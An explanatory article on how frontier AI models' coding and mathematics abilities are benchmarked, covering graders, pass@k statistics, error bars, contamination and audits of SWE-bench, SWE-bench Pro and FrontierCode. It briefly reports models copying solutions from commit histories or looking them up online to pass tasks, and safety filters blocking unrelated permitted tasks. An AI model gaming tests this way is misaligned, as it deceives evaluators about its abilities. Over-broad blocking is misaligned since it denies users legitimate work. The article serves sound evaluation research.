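# How the coding, mathematics and multi-step abilities of frontier AI models are measured

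## How a test run produces a score

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Nearly all of them are large language models, programs that read and write text and can also operate other software. People measure these models' abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. One benchmark may have 198 multiple-choice science questions, and another may have 34 engineering projects that a model can work on for close to 20 hours each. The result is usually a percentage, which buyers, researchers and governments use to judge which model is ahead. It depends on both the model and many choices made by the people who ran the test.

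Developers do much of the testing themselves and publish the results in launch tables and in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and reports mostly in-house tests. Benchmark creators keep leaderboards, and some run every model on their own machines. Independent evaluators include the companies Artificial Analysis and Vals AI and the research group Epoch AI, which runs some benchmarks itself and collects outside results for others. The nonprofit METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government institute within the standards agency NIST, drafted a set of testing practices and asked for comments on it in the agency's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.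 NAAIMES (2026), an international network of such institutes, has its own guide.

### What counts as "the model"

A developer usually sells several related models under one name, as a model family. Anthropic's family is called Claude. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Anthropic's advice on its current models: Haiku 5.5 for simple bulk work, Sonnet 5.5 for well-defined everyday jobs, Opus 5.5 as the default, and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects. The family also includes Mythos 5.2, which is "the same underlying model" as Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

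Most of these models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before and while it answers. More effort costs more money and takes more time, and it often changes the score.

A sentence like "Claude scored 49.1%" leaves out most of what a reader needs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that figure in its launch table for Fable 5.2 on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 at "Xhigh" effort, one step below the maximum. The table also lists Fable 5.2 at 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index at high effort, while most other rows use the highest setting available. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, it lists 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos.

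That gap is tiny, but safeguards can lower a score by more. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks done in a computer's command line, Anthropic measured 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The two have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal software blog, Anthropic explained in a footnote that cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

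A score also depends on what happens after a safeguard flags a request. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 go to the older Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Customers who use the API, through which other software sends the model requests, have to set up this fallback themselves. A "Fable" score can therefore include another model's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this caused trouble for outside testers of the earlier Fable 5, because Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch only in a separate log entry, while the same flag produced a refusal through the API. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* adds "Max, Default Fallback" to the name of its entry. The name is clumsy, but it includes the version, the effort level and how flagged requests were handled.

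### One coding task from start to finish

Cognition, a company that makes coding software, built FrontierCode from real changes to open-source projects. In one kind of task, the model has to fix bugs in aiohttp, a Python library that handles web traffic. The tester first copies the project's code into a container, a sealed-off workspace on a computer. The prompt describes the issue to solve.

A language model on its own only produces text, so the software around it, called the scaffold, carries out the commands it writes. The model writes a command, for instance to open a file. The scaffold executes it, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which writes the next command. The model may look for the faulty function, change it, run the project's existing tests, get an error and try again. This loop runs without human intervention until the model signals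 that the work is finished or reaches its limit on time or text. The result is a patch, a list of changes to the code.

A grader then decides whether the attempt succeeded. FrontierCode's grader first runs unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour of the code. The model has never seen these tests, and a patch that fails them fails the task. Further criteria cover code quality, such as whether the patch includes the required tests of its own.

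Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying Evals for AI Agents* calls each attempt at a task a "trial" and the complete record of what the model wrote and did during it a "transcript". Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers run each task several times. Anthropic's standard for the Fable 5.1 system card was five attempts. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, a model that succeeds in three out of five attempts earns 0.6 for that task, and the headline score is the average over all tasks.

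The setup is everything in this chain except the model: the scaffold, prompt, effort, budget, machines and grader. Each part can change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that even the memory and processing power of the test machines made a difference of 6 percentage points on an older version of Terminal-Bench.

### How graders decide

The simplest grader compares an answer with the correct one. GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, offers four options per question, and a short program searches the model's response for a letter. Epoch AI gives no points when the letter is not in the required format, so a few older models scored 13 to 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Answers in mathematics and physics are harder to compare because two equal formulas can look different. For CritPt, a benchmark of 71 research problems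 in physics, Anthropic had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare each solution with the reference.

Code allows a stricter check because the grader can run it, but the tests can be faulty. DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, uses hidden tests that often fit one particular solution. Anthropic's staff read through Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE and found some solutions that were as good as the reference or more careful. Anthropic has an interest in judging its own model's failures that way, but tests also go wrong where nobody's interest is involved. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, and Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests.

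When a task involves changing something in a system, the grader can inspect the system afterwards. If an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) reports that it has booked a flight, the grader ignores the report and checks the database for the reservation. This guards against false claims of success, but it ties the score to the end state that the task's designer had in mind. Anthropic mentions an agent that failed a test as written after finding a better solution for the user.

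A research report or a legal memo has no single correct end state, so testers use a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model checks one by one. DRACO, from the search company Perplexity, contains 100 research questions with expert-written rubrics covering accuracy, depth, presentation and citations. A model marks each criterion as met or unmet. Perplexity found that using a different judge model could shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. Anthropic cites this finding to explain why its own DRACO figures differ from Perplexity's. Rubric scores from different judges should therefore not appear in the same table.

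### One attempt or several

A model that solves a task seven times out of ten may be good enough for one use and too unreliable for another. Success can therefore be measured in three ways. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

Suppose a tester has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Then:

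pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The first formula is one minus the share of k-attempt selections that contain only failures. The second is the share that contain only successes. With ten attempts, seven of them successful, there are 120 ways to pick three. Only one of these contains all three failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or about 0.99. Thirty-five contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or about 0.29.

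| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

A shortcut for calculating pass^3 is to cube the success rate. Tessl's *anthropic evaluations*, a summary of the Anthropic guide, gives the example of a 75% success rate, for which pass^3 is about 42%. The shortcut works when the true rate is known, but it is slightly off when the rate is estimated from ten attempts. For seven successes in ten, it gives 0.34 instead of 0.29. Over many such experiments the shortcut, unlike the counting formulas, overstates consistency on average, because overestimating the rate raises its cube by more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

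Pass@k suits work where a person or program can pick out a successful attempt afterwards, such as code with reliable tests, while pass^k suits an agent that deals with customers, each of whom gets one attempt. Neither can be calculated from a benchmark's overall pass@1. If a model always solves one of two tasks and never solves the other, its pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 are all 50%. If it instead solves each task half the time, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@3 rises to 87.5% and pass^3 falls to 12.5%. Testers therefore have to calculate pass@k or pass^k for each task and then average the results.

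### The margin of error

The 198 questions of GPQA Diamond stand in for all the questions of that kind that someone might have written. A different 198 would have produced a somewhat different percentage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper by a researcher at Anthropic that much later work builds on, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from such an unseen pool. That makes the ordinary statistics of sampling available. For a pass-or-fail test with a score p on n questions, the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

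SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score of 80% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, roughly 5.6 points, so the model's true level could plausibly be from 74% to 86%. Epoch AI saw similar variation when it ran gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and randomness settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

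Repeating the test makes the score more precise by averaging out the luck in individual answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions the benchmark contains. Miller works through an example in which the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Two attempts per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, and the limit is two thirds. Under those assumptions, Epoch AI's usual 16 runs on GPQA Diamond would reduce the variance by 62.5%, so more runs would help very little and making the score much more precise would require more questions.

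The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that cannot solve a problem in French will probably miss it in German. If a model always got all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the 2,500 questions would provide only as much information as 250, and the correct interval would be about three times as wide as the formula suggests. Real cases fall between this extreme and full independence. A clustered standard error corrects for the overlap. For every pair of questions in the same group, it multiplies their differences from the average score and adds the product to the calculation, so the estimate grows when a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together. With Anthropic's models of 2024, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error on MGSM from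 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled.

Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic states a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, from 660 attempts by Mythos 5.1 and 990 by each of three other models. The simple formula gives similar figures, 1.9 points for Mythos 5.1 and 1.6 for the others, if every attempt counts as a separate question. But the benchmark has only 66 tasks, and the published figure is probably too small as a margin for command-line work in general, because it would be right only if all 66 were about equally hard for the model. For Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks and a similar number of attempts, Anthropic states 3.5 to 4.5 points. It explains that a given model solves two thirds of those tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most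 of the uncertainty comes from the tasks.

The smaller margin, which ignores variation between tasks, is appropriate for measuring how a model does on exactly these 66 tasks, but too small for estimating how it does on work of this sort. In its report AI 800-3, NIST recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the AI model's accuracy on the wider pool at once, and it tried them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. According to the literature review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical testing software are 40 to 60% too small. The correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

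### Comparing two models

When two models have worked on the same tasks, comparing their results task by task gives more information about which is better than checking whether the intervals around their scores overlap. The same questions tend to be hard for different models. A task-by-task comparison cancels out this shared difficulty, so only the tasks on which the two models differ count.

Say model A answers 158 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly and model B 146, a lead of 6.1 points. If their mistakes are unrelated, there might be 41 questions that only A got right and 29 that only B got right. The 95% interval for the lead is then 6.1 plus or minus 8.2 points, and A may not be better at all. If they mostly stumble over the same questions, the split might be 20 to 8. The totals have not changed, but the interval shrinks to 6.1 plus or minus 5.2, and the lead is probably real.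 Nobody can tell these situations apart from the two percentages. In general, with ρ for the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE(A−B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ · SE(A) · SE(B) )

Without question-level results, an outsider has to assume the correlation ρ is zero, which usually makes the interval too wide. This is a good reason for developers to publish these results, or at least the correlations.

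The gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is 5.1 points, plus or minus 4.8 if the two scores are treated as independent, so the range barely excludes zero. The small published margins are acceptable because the question is how much safeguards lower scores on these particular tasks. A task-by-task comparison would most likely give stronger evidence of a gap.

Many published gaps are smaller than that. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for such comparisons, one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Leaderboards compare many models at once, which makes false differences more likely. Six models make fifteen pairs, so even if all six were equally good, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would produce 0.75 false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model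 Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models on the same 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their order are justified only if the analysis both compares the models question by question and corrects for the number of pairs.

### When a benchmark runs out

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them, and statistical methods cannot fix this. ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, is saturated. In the table that Anthropic published in September 2026, four models score between 96.5% and 98.5% on it, and the newer Fable 5.1 scores a percentage point lower than its predecessor. The same four models score between 22.4% and 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

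The highest score a model can realistically get is often below 100%, because some tasks are faulty. Experts corrected the wording of 31 of CritPt's 71 problems after reviewers flagged them as ambiguous, incomplete or misprinted. When scores are close to that limit, a higher one may reflect a lucky guess at what a faulty question meant.

Benchmark developers respond with harder versions, and scores from different versions are not comparable. The same model, Fable 5.1, scored 50.9% on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1 at medium effort and 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0 at a higher effort. New versions may not stay difficult for long. On version 0.1 of Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, scored 24.7%. Fable 5.1 reached 52.6% in September, and Fable 5.2 reached 74.6% in November.

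## Tests of coding

Early coding tests for language models required only a single short function. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, has 164 Python problems. Each consists of a function's first line and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a few unit tests check the result. The problems have been online for years, and models do better on the ones that resemble their training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that measured this on HumanEval and a similar test, MBPP, and found a performance gap of 32 to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to the training data.

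Programmers seldom get work in that form. They mostly have to find the right place in a large program that other people wrote and change it without breaking the rest. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests this, and most later coding benchmarks are based on its design or are attempts to fix it.

### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a task

An open-source project keeps its code in a public repository, which also stores every earlier version. Users who find a bug describe it in an issue on GitHub, the website that hosts most of these projects. Someone then writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the code. The project's maintainers review the change and, if satisfied, merge it into the main version.

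SWE-bench uses closed cases of this kind from 12 Python projects. In one, from the algebra library SymPy, the issue describes a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic but sometimes misses the root zero. The model gets the text of the issue and a snapshot of SymPy from just before the fix, but not the fix that the maintainers merged.

The pull request also supplies the tests used for grading. Programmers usually add new tests along with a fix, and running the project's tests on the code before and after the change sorts them into two groups. Tests that fail before and pass after, which Epoch AI calls fail-to-pass tests, check whether the model's patch fixes the bug. Tests that pass both times, which it calls pass-to-pass tests, check whether the patch breaks anything else. The model is not given either group. The grader applies the patch to the snapshot and runs both groups, and the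 attempt succeeds only if every test passes.

Collecting realistic tasks this way takes little effort, but nobody wrote the issues or the tests for use in an exam. Some tests were so specific that they rejected correct fixes. Some issues were too vague to act on, and some tests failed for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as the version of Python on the machine. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented a cleaned-up subset. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three working independently on each, and OpenAI kept 500.

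### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became the standard coding score in launch announcements, but OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark on 23 February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

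OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow: they enforced details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. In one task, the model must make a Python tool read type hints. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name crashes before any test can check it. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered behaviour that the description left out. In the SymPy task, for example, the original pull request fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, but the model reads about only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous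 faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. That is a minimum, since nobody audited the other 362, and it is well above the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI had once estimated.

Scores kept rising anyway. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, or about 22 failures in 500 tasks. Even if every failure was on a faulty task, the model passed about 60 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. Some of those verdicts may have been too harsh, and a strong model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement or reproduce a memorized answer.

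OpenAI had evidence that models, including its own GPT-5.2, were relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To check more widely for contamination (the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the human-written fix and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it, using different prompts. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail the other model produced, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. GPT-5.2 reproduced a Django fix from a fragment of the issue.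 Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change in an astronomy library, including the programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID number.

All three models had therefore been trained on at least some of the tasks. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can correct the scores for it. The company advised other developers to stop reporting the benchmark and use SWE-bench Pro instead.

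### SWE-bench Pro and its faults

*SWE-Bench Pro*, a paper by the data company Scale AI, describes the company's replacement benchmark, which has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects, the 858 held-out tasks come from 12 others, and the remaining 276 come from the private code of 18 startups. The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Scale expected AI developers to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. Scale publishes results for the startup tasks on a separate leaderboard and, according to its research arm, Scale Labs, publishes none for the held-out tasks.

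SWE-bench Verified is entirely in Python, while the public part of SWE-bench Pro also includes Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, as the Center for AI Safety notes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The center switched its own dashboard to Pro and tests every model on it with the same setup.

The top score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, the latter matching the score Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 in June 2026. By October there were three different "best" scores. Morph, a vendor of coding software, lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 among developer-reported results, 61.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 on Scale AI's public leaderboard, and 51.5% for the same Muse model on the startups' code. Morph attributes the differences to scaffolds and task sets, but this is only part of the explanation, because the highest score belongs to a different model and several of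 the strongest models have no entry on Scale's leaderboards. Scale gives every model up to 250 turns and doesn't limit the cost. Muse Spark's ten-point drop on the startups' private code is more informative, but it could mean that those tasks are harder or that the public ones are more familiar.

In July 2026 OpenAI audited Pro as well, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter read the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code then reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five engineers to a task, and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

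Some of the faults were familiar, such as tests that enforce unstated details and prompts that omit what the tests require. A few prompts pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The audit also found tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes passed. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all public tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. Tests that check too little raise scores while the other faults lower them, so a Pro score can't be corrected by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

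OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Artificial Analysis had already removed Pro from its rankings for another reason. It had found some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of all changes to the code, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE. On September 22, Scale released a second version of the public part with 642 validated tasks, according to Morph. If these all come from the original 731, Scale removed 89, far fewer than either of OpenAI's counts, and must have repaired or defended the rest.

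### New issues and private code

One way to avoid contamination is to use issues newer than the model. SWE-rebench, which the cloud company Nebius started in 2025, does this with a program that searches GitHub for recently resolved issues, sets up each project and checks that its tests run. The leaderboard uses one scaffold for all models and marks results where an issue is older than the model's release. Automation makes it possible to keep adding tasks, but people don't check each one, so some may have tests that are too narrow or too wide, as in the original SWE-bench. The tasks also become outdated as newer models appear, so scores from March and September may refer to different tasks. Only models tested on the same batch are comparable.

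The other way is to use code that was never public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) describes a test built from working software licensed from companies, including an events app with more than 200,000 users. In one task, a billing service leaves tax off every invoice. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, some charge no tax, and certain customers are exempt. The model has to work out from the code how these rules fit together. Each model runs in the coding tool that its users would normally choose, so the results reflect both the model and the tool.

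Claude Fable 5.1 came first on Real-SWE with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last of eight with 16.2%. These scores are low for models that do so well on SWE-bench, and they are good evidence that current models often fail at business software of this kind. They are very weak evidence about which model is best at it, because Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Each model attempted each task eight times, and Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of its 80 attempts, compared with 27 for GPT-6 Astra. The 95% interval around Fable 5.1's score would be about 11 points on each side if all ten tasks were equally hard for it, and about 30 points on each side if it always solved some tasks and never solved the others.

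### Whether maintainers would accept the code

All of these benchmarks except the original HumanEval grade changes to existing projects, where maintainers expect not only working code but also tests, documentation and a style that matches the rest of the project.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared how often a model's code passed hidden tests with how often it was ready to merge. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human programmers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the maintainers' hidden tests in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches, four of which had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one had a fault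 in its main function that the hidden tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, a third of the time the whole task had originally taken. These estimates are rough and come from a tiny sample, and both projects have unusually high standards.

In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had previously merged, and accepted only 68% of these. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. Reviewers evidently disagree about what counts as good code, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. An acceptance rate of 34% therefore becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

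After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted scores were 24 points below the benchmark scores on average, and without the adjustment the difference was 35 points. Some rejections were about style, but others were for patches that broke other code or didn't fix the bug. It seems to be rare for the tests to fail a valid patch. When the maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, they found a valid fix for only one issue.

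It is less clear whether the difference is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the effect mostly disappears when the comparison includes only the best model of each period.

METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. But the models got only one try, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks that better prompting might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the figure of one half may not apply to the models of late 2026.

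### FrontierCode

Cognition tried to build the maintainers' standard into the grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the benchmark, which the company released in June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The prompts are a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro because the model should work out a project's conventions from its code, as a new contributor would.

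Each task has a list of criteria. Some are blockers, which a patch must meet for the maintainer to merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. The grader runs the usual hidden tests and also runs the model's own tests on the old, broken code. The model's tests must fail there, because a test that passes on the broken code can't detect the bug. The grader also limits which files a patch may change and how long it may be. Because hidden tests can be too narrow, another language model adjusts them to the names that the patch uses. A language model also judges style and readability.

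The blockers can be strict. One task is to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later redirected the warnings, only the first line of that warning would go to the new place, so the patch gets zero. The objection is sensible, but METR's maintainers turned down a third of the human code that their own projects had merged, and another maintainer might have let this patch pass with a comment. A score for human programmers would show how much of the difficulty is a matter of taste, but Lu and colleagues don't give one.

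Opus 4.8 led the first FrontierCode results with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Claude Fable 5 soon reached about 30% on that subset, and Cognition's engineers at first suspected a bug. Version 1.1 scores a run as zero if the model looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

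By October the leading models had similar scores on version 1.1, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced it with harder tasks. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code, and there are 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists elsewhere, the model should fix both.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Drop in points | Version 2.0 |
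|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |

Eleven points separate these models on the old version and 28 on the new one.

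One of the models in the table, SWE-2, is Cognition's own. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised in September that the model was within one point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1, at a much lower price. A month later, SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth on version 2.0. The drop might suggest that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the old tasks, but the table contains some evidence against this. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 leads Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so the gain from that training carried over to the new tasks. Even so, Cognition writes the benchmark, keeps most of it secret and sells one of the models it tests.

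Other companies have begun to grade quality too. Snorkel AI, which makes data and benchmarks for AI developers, has a test called Senior SWE-bench that counts only solutions that are correct and show "taste". Four models are tied for first place at 34.7%, so the test probably has few tasks.

### An audit trail for leaderboards

Verified was a recommended benchmark for 18 months, and Pro for less than five. In an article accepted for publication in *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would list who reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to guard against leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If one part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also give a separate score for that part.

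He wants the same for developers' internal benchmarks. In its launch announcement for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on a test named "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without saying what the test contains or who checked it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published Pro scores with footnotes about signs of memorisation.

OpenAI published the overall share of broken tasks from its two audits but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders cannot recalculate any model's score with the broken tasks excluded. Releasing the verdicts for Verified, which OpenAI no longer uses, would do little harm. For a benchmark still in use, a public list of hidden requirements would help developers train for the test. FrontierCode and Real-SWE depend entirely on secrecy, but their makers could let an outside auditor see the tasks and publish only the findings.

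## Tests of mathematics

A mathematical answer is right or wrong, but checking it can take a script a fraction of a second or a group of experts two days. Evaluators use four methods: they compare the final answer with a reference answer, ask experts to read the proof, ask a language model to read it, or have a computer check a formal version of it.

### What each check misses

The first 100 odd numbers add up to 10,000, and a script can check a model's answer against that figure with very little computation. But a model can get full marks by calculating the first few totals (1, 4, 9, 16) and extrapolating the pattern of squares, without proving that it holds. Answer matching also fails when the reference answer is wrong, and it only works for questions with a definite answer, such as a number or a formula.

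Grading a proof, such as a proof that the first n odd numbers always add up to n², requires reading the argument. Experts can find gaps in it and judge whether it is clear and credits earlier work, but they are slow and expensive, sometimes disagree, and have to grade new proofs for every new model. A language model can grade far more proofs in the same time, usually with a marking scheme and a correct solution for comparison. It may still miss a gap in a confidently written proof, especially if it could not have solved the problem itself.

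Lean is a programming language for proofs. The user writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. A proof that passes is correct. But the kernel checks the proof only against the statement as written, which may differ from the question mathematicians meant to ask. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a conjecture about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several exact meanings. An AI system disproved the conjecture for one meaning and proved it for another, while the conjecture was still open for a third.

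Tests that use Lean also measure a separate skill, translating an argument into Lean. A model may find a correct argument and fail to translate it, often because Lean's mathematical library lacks a theorem that the argument needs. The best models have become good at this. *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 49 of 56 research-level translation tasks in a test by Vals AI, and that GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 48 each. The theorem in the article's title has a six-page published proof that led to a dead end in Lean, and Astra found another way to prove it.

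### School problems and the AIME

The early mathematics benchmarks all used answer matching. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, has about 8,500 word problems for schoolchildren. MATH, from the same year, has 12,500 problems from American school competitions. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that the top models scored above 90% on both by November 2024. GSM1k, a newly written test designed to match GSM8K, showed that some models owed part of their GSM8K score to memorization.

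Developers then turned to the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. It has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. New questions appear each year, which limits contamination, but the test is now saturated as well. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 100% on the 2026 questions and GPT-5.4 at 99.2%, a gap equivalent to one wrong answer in 120.

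A perfect AIME score is weaker evidence of mathematical creativity than it might seem. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a mathematician who has written competition problems, argues that the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar ones. The difficulty is in doing the calculation correctly in the 12 minutes available per problem. The mathematician also found it surprisingly hard to write creative problems whose answer is a number.

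### Olympiad proofs

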